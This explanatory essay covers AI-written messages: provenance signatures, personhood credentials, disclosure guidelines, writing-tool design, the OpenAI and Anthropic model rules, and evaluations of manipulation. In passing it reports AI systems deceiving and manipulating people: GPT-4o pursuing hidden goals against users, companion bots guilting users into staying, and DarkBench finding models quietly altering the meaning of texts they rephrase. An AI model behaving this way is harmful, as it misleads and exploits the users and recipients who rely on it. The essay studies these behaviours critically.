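A file can carry a signed record of where it came from, so software doesn't have to infer its origin. The main standard for these records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The program or camera that creates a file attaches a short record, which might include the tool's name and the time. The record also includes a hash, a string of characters computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. The maker then signs the record with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed.

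A signed record of origin can identify either an AI or a trusted human source. Claude attaches these records to the images it makes, and some camera manufacturers use the same standard for photographs. A newspaper could sign its articles. If officials routinely signed their voicemails, the ministers who heard from the Marco Rubio impersonator could have noticed that the signature was missing. A valid signature doesn't show that the content is true, because a newspaper can sign an article that contains a mistake.

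In 2026, signed records are far more useful for files than for messages. They can be embedded in a PDF or a Word document, but they are lost when someone copies the text into an email. Puccetti describes attempts to hide a record among invisible characters in the text itself, but this work is at an early stage and the hidden records are easy to remove. Even image files lose their records when someone takes a screenshot or converts the format. The Code encourages platforms to preserve these records but doesn't require it.

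Privacy is a serious objection, because a record can contain the author's name or email address, which could expose a whistleblower who sends a document to a journalist. C2PA's defenders can reply that a record needs to identify only the tool, and the Code tells companies to keep private information out of the records it encourages. Another objection is that people without the right devices will look less trustworthy. The usual answer, that a missing record proves nothing because so many get lost, is correct, but experiments on the replicant effect suggest that people who expect fakes won't always be so careful.

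### Proving that a person is present

A personhood credential lets its holder prove digitally that they are a real person without revealing who they are. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues set out the idea in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government office, first checks that someone is a real person who hasn't already received a credential from it. The issuer might require a visit in person, which an AI system can't make. The holder's phone can then prove to a website that it has a valid credential without revealing which one.

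Each website sees a different pseudonym for the same person. If a forum bans someone, he can't return under a new name with the same credential, but the forum can't connect him with his account on a dating site. The proposal requires that the issuer and the websites be unable to link his accounts even if they share their records.

These credentials would be most useful against large numbers of fake accounts. An operator who wants a hundred accounts to complain about a hospital would need a hundred credentials. If there were five accepted issuers, one person might get five credentials, still far fewer than the number of accounts software could invent. The operator could also pay people to lend him theirs, but that would add expense and the risk that one of them reveals the scheme.

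No such system is in general use. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, comes close. It scans people's irises to check that they haven't registered before, and it had verified more than ten million people by 2025. In 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting scans in the country. EU law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These could be used to build personhood credentials, although their main purpose is to prove who people are or facts such as their age.

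Critics worry that such a system would end anonymity online. Adler and colleagues reply that cryptography can separate the proof of being human from a person's identity, so websites would learn less than they do from a phone number or a passport scan. This is a good answer for ordinary browsing, but people would still have to trust the issuer with documents or body scans at the start, and websites could demand a name as well.

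Exclusion is harder to solve. Refugees may have no papers, some older people have no smartphone, and a dissident may not want to ask the government for anything. The proposal would have several issuers accept different kinds of proof, so that no single issuer could shut people out. But each extra issuer gives a dishonest operator another credential. Services could make credentials optional, but they can still become compulsory in practice if services hide or distrust everyone without one. Services should therefore probably ask for credentials only where the number of people matters, such as in petitions and votes, and not in ordinary conversation.

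### Why a verified person can still send AI-written text

A credential shows that a person controls an account, not that the person wrote its posts. John could pass even the strictest check and then paste in an apology from a chatbot. A digital signature on his message would prove that it came from him and that nobody had altered it since he signed it, but it wouldn't show whether he or a chatbot wrote the words.

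A credential that confirms someone is human would not stop them from inventing a story. If r/changemyview had required such credentials, the Zurich team would have struggled to run dozens of accounts, but each researcher could still have verified one account and posted as a trauma counsellor.

Software could go further and record how a message was written, including every keystroke and pause. This would catch people who paste in whole paragraphs, but not someone who reads a chatbot's draft on one screen and types it out on another. It would also let a company watch people write even their most private messages.

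## What guidelines ask of senders, designers and AI developers

John has no legal duty to mention that a chatbot drafted his apology, and the text is too short for a reliable watermark. What his friend learns about the chatbot's role depends on John, the designers of his writing tool and the company that trained the model. Guidelines now exist for all of them. Most are based on a sensible reading of the evidence, but few have been tested to see whether following them helps.

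### When a sender should disclose

In September 2026, the user experience consultancy Nielsen Norman Group published *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* It sets out PACED, a framework of five factors to weigh when deciding whether to tell readers that AI helped with a text. The group based the framework on a review of experiments, in which reactions to disclosure varied with the audience, the context, and the nature and degree of the AI's work.

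The audience matters partly because senders misjudge what it expects. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 people short scenarios and found that readers considered disclosure more necessary than writers did. A sender who asks "would I mind?" will therefore tend to disclose too little.

The penalty for using AI can disappear in some contexts. In an experiment by Purcell and colleagues, strangers read a message from another player and decided how much real money to send that person. Labelling the message as AI-assisted did not reduce the amount sent or the ratings of trustworthiness. Friends reading an apology judge AI assistance much more harshly than these strangers did.

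Fang and colleagues found that people thought disclosure more necessary when the AI's contribution was irreplaceable and went directly into the text. A useful notice explains what the AI contributed. For example, the American television station KXAN tells readers that its journalists gathered the facts, AI helped convert the story into an article, and staff edited and approved it. Emory University's *When & How to Disclose AI Use* asks its communicators to disclose substantive contributions but not grammar fixes.

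Here is how these considerations apply to two texts that a chatbot wrote almost entirely:

| | Condolence note to a friend | Summary of a work meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Someone grieving, who looks for care | Colleagues, who need the decisions and deadlines |
| Context | Private, and she may keep it for years | Routine, but a mistake could cost a week's work |
| What the AI did | Supplied the sympathy | Condensed what people had said |
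| How much it did | Nearly everything | Nearly everything |

An AI-written meeting summary needs one line naming the tool and the person who checked the decisions. State of Oregon's *User disclosure mechanism* (2026) classes meeting transcription as a low-risk use but still requires agencies to disclose it. Its general test is whether someone "would reasonably feel misled" without disclosure.

Labeling the condolence note "Written with AI" would hurt the friend, but leaving the label off would mislead her about the one thing she wants from the note. The sender should himself write down a memory of the dead person and let the model correct the spelling, which leaves nothing to disclose. A disclosure framework comes too late for such a message, because the decision that matters is how to write it.

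Another weakness of PACED is that the experiments behind it measure how readers react to labels, and don't show that senders who weigh its factors make better decisions. A company that learns its customers dislike AI could just as easily take this as a reason not to disclose its use of AI. Oregon's test is harder to abuse because it depends on whether silence would mislead people, regardless of whether disclosure would annoy them.

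### What teachers think they owe their students

Professions can be more specific because they know what people expect of them. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* shows that teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, developed their own norm before their education department issued any guidance. The researchers interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student between March and October 2026.

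The teachers mostly gave AI work that they could check against a textbook or marking scheme. Nine accepted AI drafts of lesson plans, but none let AI draft the learning objectives, and eleven did not use it for encouragement or emotional support. But several government-school teachers refused to let AI mark even quizzes that had an answer key, because students expected to see the teacher's own effort.

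The teachers disagreed about whether to tell students they had used AI. One would always disclose it. Another expected that students, if told, would dismiss the feedback as AI output that wouldn't help them improve. A third would disclose AI help with assessment but not with a welcome note. The student cared most about whether the teacher had read the work.

The researchers therefore propose that schools state when teachers must disclose AI help, and that the disclosure describe the teacher's review. Software would log the teacher's changes and draft a disclosure with a sentence such as "I marked this against the Chapter 6 rubric" and a list of the comments the teacher rewrote. The teacher would correct the draft and decide whether to share it.

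Nobody has tested this wording on students or parents, and the case for it rests on one student. Other evidence gives some reason for doubt. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell even when the person disclosing AI use said that a human had checked the result. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that detailed notices reduced trust in news articles while one-line notices did not, although about two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detail. But those notices described the AI's part. A statement about what the teacher did might be received better, and it would be easy to try.

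A loss of trust also isn't always a failure. Both kinds of notice in the news study made readers check sources more often, which is a reasonable response to learning how an article was produced.

The duty to disclose AI use can also apply to the people who set the rules. *Your AI Policy Does Not Apply to the Person Who Wrote It* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recommended in August that instructors tell students when they use AI to grade, give feedback or create assignments. Teachers who require students to declare their own AI use have little ground to object.

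### Tools that leave the sender in charge

Designers can help without relying on anyone's honesty. One proposal is to make the sender contribute something before the model writes. Nikhita Joshi and Daniel Vogel tested a version of this in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2025). People who wrote longer instructions for a short story felt more strongly that the story was theirs, and their comments suggested they had thought more about the plot. The benefit levelled off once the instructions were about three-quarters as long as the story. The researchers also found that people wrote more when short instructions meant holding down the submit button for longer.

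However, a text can feel like one's own and still misrepresent its author. In Röttger and colleagues' studies, a full draft reduced this distortion far more than bullet points did, so a tool should preferably ask for a full draft, even a rough one. For an apology, it could ask John what he regrets and refuse to invent an answer. This is a proposal, and no experiment has measured whether recipients would find such apologies more sincere.

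Another proposal is to show senders what the model changed. Philippe Laban and colleagues built an editor called InkSync (2024), which presents each change as a suggestion to accept or reject and warns the writer when a suggestion adds new information. In their user studies, people edited more accurately with it than with an ordinary chatbot. This approach would help writers catch invented facts, but it would help less when a model deletes "perhaps" or makes a complaint more cheerful, because such changes add no information and are easy to miss among many others. A warning that a sentence has become more certain than the original would be more useful, but it would need separate testing with writers and readers.

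One design recommendation in the Punjab study is to show each AI-written question beside the textbook passage it draws on. This is only an idea, but a letter-writing tool could likewise show each sentence beside the sender's note it draws on, so that a sentence with no matching note would stand out as the model's invention.

Preserving a writer's voice is the hardest of these aims. Van Nuenen found that telling a model to keep it helps only a little. Training a model on the writer's own work can help far more. SmarterArticles' *Confess and Pay* (2026) describes an experiment in which Tuhin Chakrabarty and Paramveer Dhillon compared AI writing with work by 28 writers trained in Master of Fine Arts programmes. Expert judges preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time when the AI was a standard model given instructions. After the researchers trained a model on the complete works of fifty acclaimed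 authors, the experts preferred the AI writing 62% of the time.

That result concerns literary writing, and the judges weren't friends trying to recognise the writer. Few people have written several books for a model to learn from. In Shang and colleagues' study, replies based on 90 days of an employee's chats and meetings were only modestly better than generic ones. A tool that writes convincingly in Ruth's voice would also be ideal for impersonating her. For ordinary messages, a tool that leaves most of her sentences unchanged is safer.

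### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

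OpenAI and Anthropic both let businesses give a model a persona. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Anthropic lets a business give Claude another name and personality, but not use that persona to remove Claude's principles.

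Anthropic's guidelines say Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, "even while playing a non-Claude AI persona" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). Because the rule applies only to sincere questions, it allows for fiction. If a user asks Claude to play a human detective and stay in role, Claude can keep claiming to be human in that role.

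OpenAI's value of honesty and transparency is more general. Models should be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain of. A character who tells a lonely user that it is "fully flesh and blood" clearly falls short of that. Anthropic's rule is easier for an outsider to check because it specifies the question and the required answer.

The constitution allows Claude to change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion, but treats influence that Claude would have to hide as a warning sign. OpenAI told models to avoid "steering users with an agenda" in an earlier announcement of the Spec. The new value of human agency goes a little further by asking models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Jessie's hint that she had one more thing to tell a departing user would fail both standards,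 since its only purpose was to keep the user there.

Written rules don't guarantee behaviour. In an experiment, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pursued hidden goals against its users' interests when Shen and colleagues instructed it to. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers, so models and readers learn little from them about hard cases.

### When the user and the recipient want different things

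Messages to other people are one of those hard cases. The model is helping John, who wants his apology to a friend to be as moving as possible. His friend has to decide whether to believe the apology, and she wants it to reflect what he feels.

Both companies ask their models to give the friend some weight. OpenAI asks models to take into account the foreseeable consequences of their actions and the circumstances of the people affected. Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, without representing that side's interests.

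Anthropic's honesty standards for Claude are stricter than many ordinary human ones, as Mowshowitz discusses in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, and rule out even white lies. But they govern only what Claude asserts in its own name, so they protect the recipient of an AI-written message less than they seem to. If Ruth hates a jumper from her aunt, Claude may still draft "I love it" for Ruth to send, because she is the one making the claim.

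A model should help someone write a thank-you letter for a jumper without interrogating them about it. Users would find such questioning unbearable, and they are entitled to some tact. But the model should refuse if a user asks it to invent a hospital visit to excuse his absence, or if a landlord wants a message that frightens a tenant into giving up her deposit, because the recipient could make a damaging decision based on a falsehood.

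Most requests lie somewhere between these, and the model can't verify what John feels. A workable rule would be to help freely with wording but ask before adding any claim about the sender's thoughts, efforts or experiences. For example, the model could ask John, "What have you been thinking about since it happened?" Answering takes him a minute, improves his apology and makes it better evidence for his friend, so in many cases the conflict largely disappears, unless John lies.

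### How developers test for manipulation

Developers must be able to recognise manipulation to follow a rule against it. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method that separates harmful outcomes of persuasion, such as a patient giving up her medicine, from harm in the process, such as a chatbot exploiting her fear. The process can wrong her even if she makes a good decision.

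Most safety work had concentrated on outcomes. El-Sayed and colleagues instead list mechanisms through which a model can persuade people harmfully:

- building trust and rapport, for instance through flattery
- seeming human
- personalising its messages
- deceiving people or hiding relevant information
- using manipulative strategies, such as guilt or social pressure
- changing how people see their options

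Developers can then look for the features of a model that produce each mechanism. The companion reply "I exist solely for you" makes the model seem human and also makes the user feel guilty, and a company could train its model to stop writing such replies without first proving that they had harmed anyone. The drawback is that several of the mechanisms are often innocent, as when a good nurse builds rapport with a patient or a good tutor adapts lessons to a student.

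DarkBench, a test that Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, counts features of this kind. The researchers gave 660 prompts to 14 models and had other AI models judge the replies. On average, 48% of replies contained a manipulative or otherwise deceptive pattern, with rates for individual models between 30% and 61%. The most common pattern, "sneaking", appeared in 79% of the relevant tests. It includes changing the meaning of a text the user asked the model to rephrase. The prompts were designed to bring out these patterns, so rates in everyday use are probably lower, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

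Another approach is to measure whether a model changes people's minds. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) evaluated 18 models and sorted their risks into green, yellow and red zones. A yellow rating means stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and a red rating means suspending development or deployment. Most of the models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and none were in the red. Newer models tended to score worse on safety in this area.

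The laboratory counts a significant shift in the opinion of a person or another model as successful persuasion and manipulation. This blurs the distinction El-Sayed and colleagues drew. A model that convinces someone with accurate facts would also shift opinions, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that supplying facts works best. A yellow rating therefore mostly shows that a model is influential.

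Google DeepMind tried to measure both manipulative tactics and their effects in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut and colleagues, 2026). Just over 10,000 people in the United States, Britain and India took part in studies about public policy, finance or health. The model used manipulative tactics when the researchers told it to, and it changed some participants' beliefs and behaviour. Results differed between topics and between countries, so a model that passes a test on one topic or in one country may still mislead people in another. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. Shen and colleagues had similar trouble predicting belief change from the language of a conversation. Developers need to test for both tactics and effects, because manipulative tactics can fail and a model can change people's beliefs without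 using obvious ones.

Companies also disagree about how seriously to take the results. Google added harmful manipulation to the severe risks in its safety framework in September 2025. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list in April 2025, leaving it to its Model Spec and usage policies.

### Can voluntary rules survive when honesty costs money?

An obvious objection to most of these guidelines is that they ask people to act against their own interests. SmarterArticles describes a study by Joel Carnevale, Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent in which disclosing AI use damaged a creator's reputation, whether the creator was an Oscar-winning composer or a first-year music student. Stating that no AI was involved helped a creator's reputation no more than saying nothing.

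Turner (2026), in *I’m Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, requires students to disclose AI use but sees the same problem, since a dishonest person can leave the box unchecked. AI companion companies face a similar problem, because a company whose companion politely lets users leave will lose some of their time to a rival whose companion tries harder to keep them.

One reason to disclose AI use is that hiding it can do the sender more harm later. Long, Oyewole and colleagues (2025) tested public health messages on 1,500 people. Disclosing AI use at the start made the messages less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information, but the institution kept its credibility. When people learned about the AI only afterwards, they trusted the source much less. A health department has to publish for decades, and any of its employees might reveal the AI use, so disclosure may well be in its interest,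 though not in the interest of someone sending a single cover letter.

Some fields can hold authors responsible instead of requiring disclosure. Turner cites Harlan Krumholz, editor of the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*, who explained that the journal doesn't require AI disclosures because authors answer for everything they publish. AI used in the research itself still belongs in the methods. This approach makes sense where readers mainly need the content to be correct, but it wouldn't reassure the bereaved friend, who can't judge a condolence note by checking it for errors.

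Good rules needn't depend on senders or operators being honest. A writing tool that asks for the sender's own reasons by default will ask honest and dishonest senders alike. If a model says it is an AI whenever someone sincerely asks, the user gets the truth even when the operator would rather hide it. Outsiders can also test such rules easily, as Phillips did. Once a company has published a promise, the US Federal Trade Commission can treat breaking it as a deceptive business practice.

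This reply is much weaker when companies make money from engagement. In De Freitas and colleagues' audit, the wellness app Flourish let users leave, but that doesn't pressure PolyBuzz to do the same. A company that profits when users stay can also decline to make any promises. Voluntary rules for AI companions, especially those that children use, are therefore best treated as drafts for binding ones.
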